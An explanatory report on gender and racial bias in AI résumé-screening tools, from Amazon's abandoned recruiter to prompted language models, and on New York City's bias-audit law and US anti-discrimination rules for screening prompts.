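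Training people may help a little. Bias fell by 13% among participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect groups with ideas such as good and bad. Most of the bias remained, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last beyond one session.

It would probably also help if Northgate's recruiter judged each résumé before seeing the model's score. The score couldn't influence that first judgment, and a disagreement would be a reason to look again. But the recruiter would still see only the fifty résumés that passed retrieval, so Northgate could mix in an unlabeled random sample of the rejected ones. If the recruiter advanced four of 35 sampled résumés, that would suggest that about 40 of the 350 people the software rejected were suitable.

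## How does this differ from Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool?

Amazon trained its tool on ten years of résumés it had received, mostly from men, and the tool learned to mark women down. A prompted general-purpose model doesn't learn from the employer's records, and recent models more often favor women slightly. A fault in a general-purpose model can also affect applicants at every employer that uses it, while Amazon's tool belonged to one company. In both cases, removing one clue to an applicant's gender leaves others.

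### What Amazon built

Most of what is publicly known about the project comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the work. The report doesn't give the number of points a résumé lost, so nobody can compare the size of the bias with the gaps in recent audits.

Amazon began work on the tool in 2014. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built software to find candidates and rate them from one to five stars. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each one to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. By 2015 the company had realized that the system was not treating men and women equally for software and other technical jobs.

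Amazon's tool penalized résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also gave lower ratings to graduates of two women-only colleges, which Dastin's sources didn't name. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants had, such as writing code, and favored verbs that are more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral toward the terms it had found. Dastin's sources said this didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results, though later papers usually mention only the bias. Amazon would have had good reason to drop the tool even if it had treated women fairly.

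Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they looked at them. It is therefore unclear whether any woman missed out on an interview because of the tool.

### How a classifier learns bias from past hiring

Suppose Northgate trains a classifier on 1,000 old applications, 800 from men and 200 from women. Its recruiters hired 20% of the men but only 10% of the equally qualified women. Half of the women and none of the men mention a women's team or society, so the training data includes the word "women's" even though it doesn't include anyone's gender.

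| Résumés | Number | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "women's" | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Without "women's" | 900 | 170 | 18.9% |

A simple classifier, called a logistic regression, gives each word a weight. The weight is the change in the logarithm of the odds of being hired when the word is present:

weight of "women's" = ln(10 / 90) − ln(170 / 730) ≈ −0.74.

The word therefore cuts an applicant's predicted odds roughly in half.

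Northgate's engineers notice this, delete "women's" from the vocabulary and retrain the classifier. Suppose that 60 of the 100 women who used the word had played on a women's softball team, and that nobody else mentions softball. Before the deletion, "softball" had a weight of zero, because players and non-players among those 100 women had the same hiring rate. Now it is the best remaining clue. Recruiters hired 6 of the 60 players and 174 of the other 940 applicants, so

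weight of "softball" = ln(6 / 54) − ln(174 / 766) ≈ −0.72.

The classifier now applies almost the entire penalty to a sport. The deletion helped the other 40 women only if they share no college or club that the classifier could penalize next.

The classifier learned this from the difference between men's and women's hiring rates. A mostly male workforce is not enough to cause it. If Northgate had hired 20% of the women, the same rate as for men, 80% of its hires would still have been men, but "women's" would have had a weight of zero.

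However, some tools compare a company's staff with people outside it, and a male majority on the staff can be enough to make these tools penalize the word "women's". Suppose women make up 20% of the staff and half of the outsiders, and half of all women and no men use the word on their résumés. It then appears on 10% of staff résumés and 25% of outsiders' résumés, which gives it a weight of about −1.1 even if the company hired fairly. Dastin doesn't specify which comparison Amazon's models made.

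The hiring-software company pymetrics made the second kind of comparison. It trained each classifier to distinguish at least 50 of a client's current employees from random people in pymetrics's database. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, so the classifiers had no résumé words to learn from. Pymetrics also tried to remove bias from each classifier. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

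Overall, Black applicants' selection rate was 90% of White applicants'. But among the 772 individual positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants. There were no suspicious words to delete as a fix.

Amazon later built another tool that looked for applicants who resembled its high-performing employees, according to ERE's *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign*. A 2021 internal paper concluded that the tool was "not evidencing adverse impact", but that was Amazon's own assessment.

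### How much deleting words helps

In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) measured how much real résumés reveal about an applicant's gender. They started with 709,000 résumés from eight American IT firms and matched men with women who had similar experience, education and skills. They then trained classifiers to identify each applicant's gender and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a classifier correctly picks the woman's résumé from a random pair of one man's and one woman's. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect accuracy gives 1.

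A classifier based on word counts scored 0.85 at predicting gender from the full text of résumés. Removing names, hobbies and gendered words such as "waitress" lowered this to 0.75, but a more advanced language model scored 0.82 on the same stripped résumés. Its strongest clues for women included "Wellesley", a women's college, and "hopper", presumably from the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing. Those for men included "scout" and "forklift".

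Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted more and more of the strongest clues to gender. The gender classifier's score was 0.72 with 10,000 clues deleted and 0.54, close to guessing, with 40,000 deleted. A separate model that predicted callbacks kept its accuracy until the gender score fell to about 0.7, but it was useless once gender was almost completely hidden. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers did not retrain the gender classifier after each round of deletions. A retrained classifier could have relied on other words instead, as Northgate's did.

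Partial deletion can still help a great deal. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) trained scoring models on synthetic applicants whose scores were deliberately biased by gender. They had unbiased scores too, so they knew who belonged in the top 100. The table shows how many of those 100 applicants the models placed in the top 100, across nine ways of turning applicants' biographies into numbers.

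| Biographies | Women found | Men found |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35–47% | 90–98% |
| Names, pronouns and titles removed | 61–71% | 78–86% |

The models still missed more of the qualified women, and a classifier could still identify gender 75% to 80% of the time. Training the models to discard information about gender also helped, but less than removing the words. *ConFit v2* (2025) reports a consistent result from the reverse experiment. Putting gender back into the training data of a résumé-matching model widened the gender gap in its rankings by about 10%, although only around 15% of the résumés included gender.

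### Trained and prompted tools

Proxies are a problem for general-purpose models too, as the experiments with college names and AI-written résumés showed. Most other features of the Amazon case apply less directly to these models.

| | Amazon's tool | Prompted general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of bias | The company's own past applicants | Broad text, the developer's post-training and the employer's prompt |
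| Likely direction | Against groups the company rarely hired | Often slightly toward women and Black applicants, but it varies |
| Who can inspect it | The company's engineers | Anyone can test the model, but few can examine its internal numbers |
| What the employer can change | The data, the vocabulary and the model | The prompt, the résumé text and the choice of model |
| Who shares a fault | One company | Every employer that uses the model |

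An employer can often use its hiring records to predict which group a classifier trained on them will favor. Those records don't help predict the bias of a general-purpose model, and most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested slightly favored women.

A trained tool isn't always more biased than a general-purpose model. In the comparison by Anzenberg and colleagues, software removed names and other personal details from every résumé, and the prompt told the general-purpose models in capital letters not to judge by race or gender. These models' selection rates still differed more by race than the trained product's did. On gender, however, even the figures from the product's own vendor show a better result for GPT-4o, which selected men and women almost equally, while the trained product favored women, with a ratio of 0.93.

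Engineers can inspect a simple classifier more easily than a language model, because they can read the weight it gives to the word "women's", whereas a language model has billions of weights and none of them belongs to a single word. But outsiders can test a commercial language model more easily than they could test Amazon's tool, which the public learned about only because insiders talked to a reporter. Anyone can run a paired audit on a commercial model for the price of the queries, although the audit won't include an employer's private prompt.

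Engineers can guarantee that a word has no effect on a classifier by deleting it from the classifier's vocabulary. Telling a language model to ignore the word is much quicker, but the word may still have some effect.

### Putting past hires back into the prompt

Northgate's unconfigured model has learned nothing from Northgate's recruiters. But someone could introduce the company's hiring patterns by pasting in the résumés of its ten best payroll analysts and asking for more people like them. If eight are men from the same college, the examples contain much the same pattern that a classifier would learn. The model might consider only their payroll skills, but the prompt doesn't instruct it to. Fine-tuning a general-purpose model, which means training it further, on Northgate's past decisions would recreate Amazon's problem in full.

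An employer that wants to include examples could invent them, varying the names, colleges and hobbies so that only the relevant skills separate good applicants from weak ones.

### When many employers share a fault

A woman whom Amazon's tool marked down could apply to another company with its own recruiters. If several companies screen résumés with the same AI model, she may face the same bias at each of them.

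Bommasani and colleagues found some evidence of this with pymetrics, where different companies shared 42 of the classifiers. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software rejected 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. In Kline and colleagues' field experiment, by contrast, rejection by every employer was about as common as if the employers had decided independently.

Using different language models may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of résumés and jobs, then compared a sample of the ratings with those of human raters. The models tended to differ from the human raters in the same direction. The typical correlation between two models' differences was about 0.65, and the more accurate models agreed more with each other. Some of these shared differences may be due to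 mistakes by the human raters.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used one model that gave consistent scores, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would have received no interviews.

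Bone and colleagues found that post-training raised the share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models rejected most of the time, from 5.6% to 17.3%. Many of those applicants may have been a poor match for the job, and good human recruiters would also agree about them. The study separated agreement about qualifications from shared demographic bias. Post-training raised the average correlation between models by 0.38 for decisions unrelated to demographics, but by only 0.09 for their demographic biases.

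*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm necessarily excludes more people than separate ones. In its example, 90 firms each hire one person from the same 100 candidates. Even if every firm ranks the candidates identically, those who lose to the top candidate at one firm can get a job at another, because the top candidate is no longer available. Ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. According to the paper, a single algorithm is more likely than many to be biased against a group, but a group can also lose out under many different algorithms.

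This is a good reply to the claim that shared algorithms reduce the number of people hired, but it is less reassuring about who the ten are. If the shared algorithm underrates older applicants, they are more likely to be among the ten, and applying to more firms won't help them much. Employers might make less similar decisions if they use different prompts, but not if they all copy a software vendor's template.

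## What do New York City's bias-audit rules test, and what would they miss?

New York City requires employers that rely on automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year, and to publish the results. The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. It leaves out age, and no result counts as a failure. The rules don't address changes to a tool between audits, although an employer can change how a language model behaves by adding a paragraph to its prompt.

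### Which tools count

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. The law covers tools that assess applicants for jobs at an office in the city, even if they would work there only part-time, and for remote jobs attached to such an office. According to DCWP's Q&A document, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law applies to early screening as well as the final decision.

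A covered tool produces a prediction or classification, such as a score, and a computer has chosen at least some of the inputs or their importance. The employer also has to give the output a lot of influence. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists three ways of doing so:

- relying on the output alone
- giving it more weight than any other criterion
- using it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other evidence, including a person's judgment

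Suppose Northgate's payroll job is in Brooklyn. Its embedding model rejects 350 of the 400 applicants on similarity alone, so the law almost certainly applies to that stage. DCWP's examples of a covered output include a ranking of candidates by how well their cover letters match the job description. For the other fifty applicants, the law applies if the recruiter mostly follows the language model's scores, but not if the score is one factor among several and gets no more weight than the others. An outsider can't tell which is happening, and Northgate may not know either, since reviewers tend to follow an AI's recommendations.

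Software that extracts text from PDFs is exempt because the rule excludes tools that only translate or transcribe. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that only summarizes résumés, since a summary is neither a score nor a transcription. DCWP also exempts searches of a résumé bank for people who have not applied for a specific job, so a recruiter could run the same model on the same résumés without an audit before anyone applies.

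### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. These ratios can reveal a preference for women as well as for men.

The categories come from a federal form on which employers report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workforce. They don't include age or disability. A model with a strong preference for younger applicants, like several that Bone and colleagues tested, could therefore have perfect impact ratios. A model told to reject anyone who graduated before 1993 could also have perfect ratios if older applicants were spread evenly across the city's categories.

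The rule sets no pass mark, not even the four-fifths threshold. DCWP confirms that Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The rule's example of a scoring tool, which rates applicants for "culture fit", has an impact ratio of 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with those results could publish them and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

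For tools that give scores, the auditor compares each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median of all applicants. The employer's actual cut-off may be far from the median, so the audit can show an advantage for the wrong group. In the test of GPT-3.5 by Gaebler and colleagues, the median rating for teaching applicants was 4 out of 5, so only a 5 would count as above it, and Black and Hispanic applicants received 5s at higher rates than White applicants. If the school district interviewed everyone rated 4 or 5, White applicants would have the advantage. These differences were imprecisely estimated, but the formula would cause the same problem with larger ones.

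### Reading an audit table

Suppose Northgate fills five jobs in a year and advances 50 of the 400 applicants for each job. To keep the table short, all 2,000 applicants are Black or White, with 500 in each combination of race and sex. A real table would have seven categories for race and ethnicity.

| Category | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 115 | 11.5% | 0.85 |
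| Women | 1,000 | 135 | 13.5% | 1.00 |
| White | 1,000 | 130 | 13.0% | 1.00 |
| Black | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% | 0.92 |
| White men | 500 | 65 | 13.0% | 0.93 |
| White women | 500 | 65 | 13.0% | 0.93 |
| Black men | 500 | 50 | 10.0% | 0.71 |
| Black women | 500 | 70 | 14.0% | 1.00 |

The table contains three comparisons, each with its own top group. Every ratio is above 0.8 by sex alone and by race alone, but in the combined rows Black men advance at only 71% of the rate of Black women. An and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5's scores, where higher marks for Black women hid lower marks for Black men. The requirement to report combinations of sex and race is probably the most useful part of the city's rules.

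Even so, a ratio of 0.71 is not conclusive. If the model treated Black men and Black women alike, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance slightly more than 5% of the time. DCWP sets no standard for statistical significance, and the published summary doesn't have to report it.

Small categories make this worse. In the rule's example of a tool that selects applicants, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17, and one more selection would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The auditor could also leave their ratio out, since the rules allow this for any category with less than 2% of the data. The summary would still have to give the number of applicants, their selection rate and the reason for the exclusion.

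The figures in a published table are also worth checking, because those in DCWP's own example are inconsistent. The example gives Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50%, but the rates for Hispanic men and Hispanic women are 43.9% and 43.2%. A few applicants are missing from the combined table, but far too few to explain the difference. Adding the men and women together gives an impact ratio of about 0.84, not the 0.97 in the example.

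### The data behind the audit

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real applicants. Auditors aren't allowed to infer anyone's race or sex from a name. They leave out people who didn't report these traits and state how many they left out.

An employer without enough records for a statistically meaningful audit can use test data instead, and DCWP doesn't specify how to create them. A paired-résumé audit, which uses invented or altered applicants, would presumably qualify, so Northgate could rely on one before launching its tool. But an employer with three years of sufficient records may no longer rely on test data, according to an example in the rule. Established users therefore have to base the required audit on data that can't separate the effect of a name from differences in qualifications. The auditor can still add a paired test, because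 the city's calculations are only a minimum.

The auditor has a good deal of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says the rules leave open how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. An employer can also exclude certain periods or regions if it discloses the choice. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the impact ratios themselves among the problems they met building software for these audits.

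Auditors can't have worked on the tool, and they can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. DCWP doesn't approve auditors. A vendor may arrange the audit of its own product, but the employer is still responsible for making sure an audit took place.

### What applicants get to see

Before using the tool, the employer has to post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary includes the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, and the rates and impact ratios. It must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

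Applicants who live in the city must also get at least ten business days' notice of the tool and the qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation, but DCWP's rule doesn't require the employer to offer an alternative process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nevertheless describes this as a right to "opt out". The law firm puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

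### Few employers posted anything

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). The reports were often hard to find, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, so an ordinary applicant would probably have found fewer.

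These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool has enough influence on its decisions for the law to apply. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply will post nothing, and it will look the same as an employer that uses no AI.

The published audits are also unlikely to be a representative sample, because an employer with a poor result has a reason to conclude that its recruiters, rather than the tool, make the decisions, and that it therefore doesn't have to publish. The average of the posted impact ratios would probably make the tools in use look fairer than they are.

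### Enforcement so far

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was sent to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

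DCWP reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, some involving the auditor's independence or the data and methods. Nobody has established that all 17 were real violations. Companies that hadn't published an audit may well have done worse, since those that had were probably more careful.

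DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. For example, it agreed to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and consult the city's technology office. It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

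Waiting for complaints is a poor way to enforce this law, because applicants who receive no notice usually can't know that software was involved. The employers that ignore the law most completely are therefore the least likely to draw complaints.

The rules do not appear to have changed in 2026. In August, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still linked to the 2021 law and the 2023 rule. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

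Enforcement may become stricter under DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Levine spoke at a City Council hearing on AI in October, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes his strategy as enforcing existing laws.

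### Adverse impact that disappears in the total

An employer can publish an audit that combines its records with other employers'. Bommasani and colleagues show how much combining records can hide, using pymetrics data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. The pymetrics tool was based on games. It was not a language model and did not read résumés, so the study is evidence about how to audit a shared tool rather than about how language models treat applicants.

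Among applicants who reported their race, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. All the impact ratios are about 0.9 or higher, and pymetrics's own researchers also found no cause for concern in the combined data in an earlier analysis.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, because US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule job by job. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

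| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio in the combined data | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The share of applications is much higher than the share of positions because some affected positions attracted many applicants. Grouping positions by occupation again hid most of the problem, with only architecture and engineering still having ratios below 0.8.

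The true extent could be larger, since about 60% of applicants had no race on record and the researchers excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported theirs. But the researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. Adverse impact is a reason to investigate a tool, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

The researchers recommend measuring adverse impact for each position, and they warn that the city's guidance may suggest combining positions instead. The rule's example combines one vendor's records from several employers into a single table. DCWP also states that employers in a combined audit don't have to be hiring for the same type of job.

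### A vendor's audit and an employer's prompt

Pymetrics used 555 models for its clients' 1,746 positions, so its effect on a group could differ from one position to another. The effect could also differ between clients when a vendor runs one language model with a different prompt for each, because the prompt can change how the model treats applicants.

Suppose a vendor has ten clients, and each receives 1,000 applications from Black applicants and 1,000 from White applicants. For nine of the clients, the model advances half of each group. The tenth, Northgate, has added to its prompt the profile of a close-knit team that wants someone who will fit in. For Northgate, the model advances 500 White applicants and only 300 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.60. In an audit that combines all ten clients, the totals are 5,000 White applicants and 4,800 Black applicants advanced, a ratio of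 0.96.

Under the rules, Northgate can rely on the combined audit and post the 0.96 as long as it gave the auditor its own records. If Northgate has never used the tool, it can rely on the audit without contributing any records. In that case, the result doesn't measure the effect of Northgate's prompt, because nobody has yet used that prompt on an applicant.

### Does a new prompt need a new audit?

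The rules require a tool to have been audited within the past year. Neither the rules nor DCWP's published answers mention changes to a tool, so what follows is interpretation.

On a narrow reading, the tool is the vendor's product or the underlying model, and the prompt is a setting. Northgate could then add several paragraphs of company values the day after its audit and wait a year for the next one. On a broader reading, the tool is whatever process produces the score. The law's definition, as quoted by DLA Piper, covers a computational process derived from machine learning or similar techniques. The prompt is part of that process, so changing it enough could create a new tool that needs its own audit.

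The evidence better supports the broader reading. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's culture text to a prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet's preference for Black applicants rose from one percentage point to nine, although the model had not changed. But requiring an audit for every corrected typo would be unreasonable, and the rules don't specify how large a change must be to require one. The same question arises when a developer updates a model without changing its name.

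The notice to applicants has to list the qualifications or characteristics that the tool will assess. If Northgate tells its model to look for people who "commit for the long term", a notice that mentions only payroll and spreadsheet skills is out of date. Northgate would probably have to revise the notice and wait ten business days before using the new prompt. An anti-bias instruction adds no new criterion, so it probably wouldn't require a new notice.

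The next annual audit may not isolate the effect of the new prompt either, because historical data can include results from both prompts. Suppose the model advances 12% of each racial group under the old prompt, but 12% of White applicants and 9% of Black applicants under the new one. The impact ratio for the new prompt is 0.75. If each prompt screens the same number of applicants, the annual selection rates are 12% and 10.5%, and the ratio is about 0.88. Northgate could ask the auditor to use only records from the new prompt and explain why. But it could also ask the auditor to drop the months with the worst results, as long as it disclosed and explained that choice.

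### Would an audit detect a two-point gap?

Most gaps in recent yes-or-no audits of unconfigured models are under two percentage points, and a city audit would seldom draw attention to a gap of that size. At Northgate's usual selection rate, a two-point gap means selecting 12.5% of one group and 10.5% of the other, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. If a tool advanced about half of its applicants, as in the rule's example, the ratio would be 0.96. The gap would appear in the audit's table, but most readers would consider either ratio a good result.

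Even Claude 4 Sonnet's nine-point gap between races with Meta's text gives a selection-rate ratio of about 0.88, close to parity, because the model advanced most applicants of both races. Audits can more easily detect bias in a tool that advances few applicants, and GPT-4o's ratio of 0.67 under the "top 10%" rule would stand out in any audit.

Sample size is another obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 12.5% and 10.5%, an auditor would need about 4,000 applicants in each group. Northgate has 1,000 of each race in a year. A paired audit needs a smaller sample because it compares each résumé with itself under another name. If the model changed its answer as often as GPT-3.5-turbo did in the audit by Gao and colleagues, about 1,000 pairs would be enough to detect a gap of two percentage points. Northgate could run those 2,000 prompts before using the new wording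 on any applicant, whereas the city's audit needs records of applicants the tool has already accepted or rejected.

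## What may an employer lawfully tell the model to do?

US employers may tell a model to ignore race and gender and to apply criteria that the job requires. They generally may not tell it to favor applicants of an under-represented race or gender, or to raise one group's scores until selection rates match. No court appears to have ruled on the wording of a screening prompt, so this answer is based on rules that predate such prompts.

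Most of those rules come from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Separate federal laws cover age and disability.

### Ignoring race and gender

Title VII prohibits an employer from refusing to hire someone because of traits such as race and gender. An applicant only has to show that the trait was "a motivating factor", even if other factors contributed. An instruction to ignore race and gender repeats this prohibition, so it is plainly lawful.

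An employer cannot defend against a discrimination claim by showing that its prompt told the model not to discriminate if the model did so anyway. The five models in the Japanese study, for example, still favored women after being told to ignore gender.

### Applying job criteria

Northgate can choose its own criteria, provided it doesn't choose them in order to exclude a group. If a criterion has a disparate impact, Title VII sets out three steps:

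1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Northgate's database certificate requirement, which had an impact ratio of 0.625, might pass the second step but fail the third, because assessing the skill itself raised the ratio to 0.82 and identified people who could do the same work.

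The layout of the prompt may also affect how much Northgate has to justify. Applicants normally have to identify the specific criterion that caused the disparity, but if the parts of a process can't be separated, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. If the model gives a single score based on a job description, a page of values and a team profile, their effects would be hard to separate, and Northgate might have to justify all of it. With a rubric that scores each criterion separately, Northgate could show which one caused the disparity and defend only that one.

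A requirement for three years of payroll experience is easy to connect to a payroll job. A preference for "plain speaking" is harder to connect, and a preference for applicants who will "commit for the long term" is riskier still, because it could count against those with career gaps.

### Favoring under-represented applicants

An employer might tell the model to prefer applicants from under-represented groups when qualifications are similar. Even as a tie-breaker, this makes race or sex a motivating factor in the decision. Title VII doesn't require employers to give preferences to correct an imbalance in their workforce, so an imbalance doesn't justify the preference.

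White and male applicants can challenge such a preference on the same terms as anyone else. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Marlean Ames, a straight woman who said her employer had passed her over in favor of gay colleagues. A lower court had required extra evidence from her because she belonged to a majority group. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that Congress had established "the same protections for every 'individual'", as quoted in OPB's *Supreme Court makes it easier to claim ‘reverse discrimination’ in employment* (2025). The Court did not decide whether Ames had suffered discrimination.

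In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court made a narrow exception for limited preferences under formal plans to correct conspicuous imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs. A sentence in a prompt is not a formal plan. The Court has not overruled these decisions, but today's Court might not extend them.

Federal age and disability laws don't stop an employer from preferring an older applicant to a younger one, or a disabled applicant to one without a disability. The disability guidance that Glazko and colleagues gave GPT-4 would therefore carry less federal legal risk than similar guidance about race, though state law may be stricter.

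### Raising scores until selection rates match

Title VII addresses this instruction almost word for word. In 1991 Congress barred employers from changing applicants' results on employment-related tests, or using "different cutoff scores", because of their race or sex. If Northgate required a 7 from men but only a 6 from women, it would be using different cutoff scores. Telling the model to add a point to every woman's score would have the same effect.

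Scoring someone differently because of sex would violate the main prohibition even if a model's rating of a résumé isn't a "test". Northgate could argue that it isn't, and the statute doesn't define the word.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how far this principle extends. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams in 2003. On the lieutenant exam, 58.1% of White candidates passed, compared with 31.6% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates (impact ratios of 0.54 and 0.34). All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were White. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Some White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed then sued.

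The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters, holding that discarding results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer can justify it only with "a strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. Exam results that failed the four-fifths rule were not enough to meet that standard. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job-related, or that it had refused an equally good and less discriminatory alternative. The exam's designers had interviewed officers and ridden along with them to learn what the job required, so the city had no such evidence.

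The Court also considered two less drastic changes: counting the oral exam for 70% of the total instead of 40%, and rounding scores so that more candidates tied. It found that making either change after seeing the results, to help minority candidates, could violate the ban on adjusting scores. Northgate would be doing the equivalent if it screened 400 real applicants, looked at the results by race, then reweighted its rubric and screened the same people again.

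Employers have more freedom before they give a test. The Court said they may consider how to design it fairly and may work to ensure that all groups have a fair chance to apply. Northgate could therefore try several prompts on invented résumés and choose one before screening any real applicants. It could also advertise the job more widely.

Northgate's reason for choosing a prompt still matters. If it picks the one in which changing a name has the least effect, it is making the model treat people alike. If it picks the one that produces a desired racial mix, it is closer to designing a process to reach a hidden quota, which Justice Antonin Scalia argued in a separate opinion in *Ricci* is still intentional discrimination. In audit measures, aiming for a callback gap of zero is much safer than aiming for an impact ratio of one.

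### When the model favors Black or female applicants

After *Ames*, an employer can't assume that the slight preference many recent models show for Black or female applicants is legally safer than the older bias against them. Gao and colleagues write that a screener that favors one group "in either direction" fails to treat applicants equally.

A rejected White applicant who claimed disparate treatment would still normally have to prove intent, and an employer may not know that its model responds to names. Courts have not settled whether the model's use of a name counts as the employer's own decision. An employer has a weaker defense if it ran a paired audit, found the preference and kept using the model.

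Disparate impact doesn't require intent, and Title VII's wording doesn't limit it to minority groups. A gap of one or two points would rarely be large enough to support a claim, but GPT-4o's impact ratio of 0.67 for men, under Meta's culture text and a "top 10%" rule, might support one.

An employer that discovers the model favors Black or female applicants shouldn't tell it to subtract points from them, since that would also adjust scores by race or sex. Removing names avoids the problem because it treats every résumé the same way.

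This affects the values statements that employers put in prompts. If an employer pastes in a careers-page line such as "we want a team that reflects the communities we serve", it becomes an instruction that could influence each decision, and an applicant's lawyer could present it as evidence of the employer's intent. A statement that the company gives everyone an equal opportunity doesn't carry that risk. But cutting the diversity language may remove the evidence without removing the preference, as happened when Karvonen and Marks trimmed Meta's text.

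### Disparate impact after the 2025 executive order

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the three-step test remains law. Federal agencies can still bring disparate-treatment cases, such as the one against iTutorGroup over its age limits.

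Applicants can still sue over disparate impact themselves. They first have to file a charge with the EEOC, but they can go to court without its support. In practice, they lose the help of an agency that can investigate an employer before any lawsuit.

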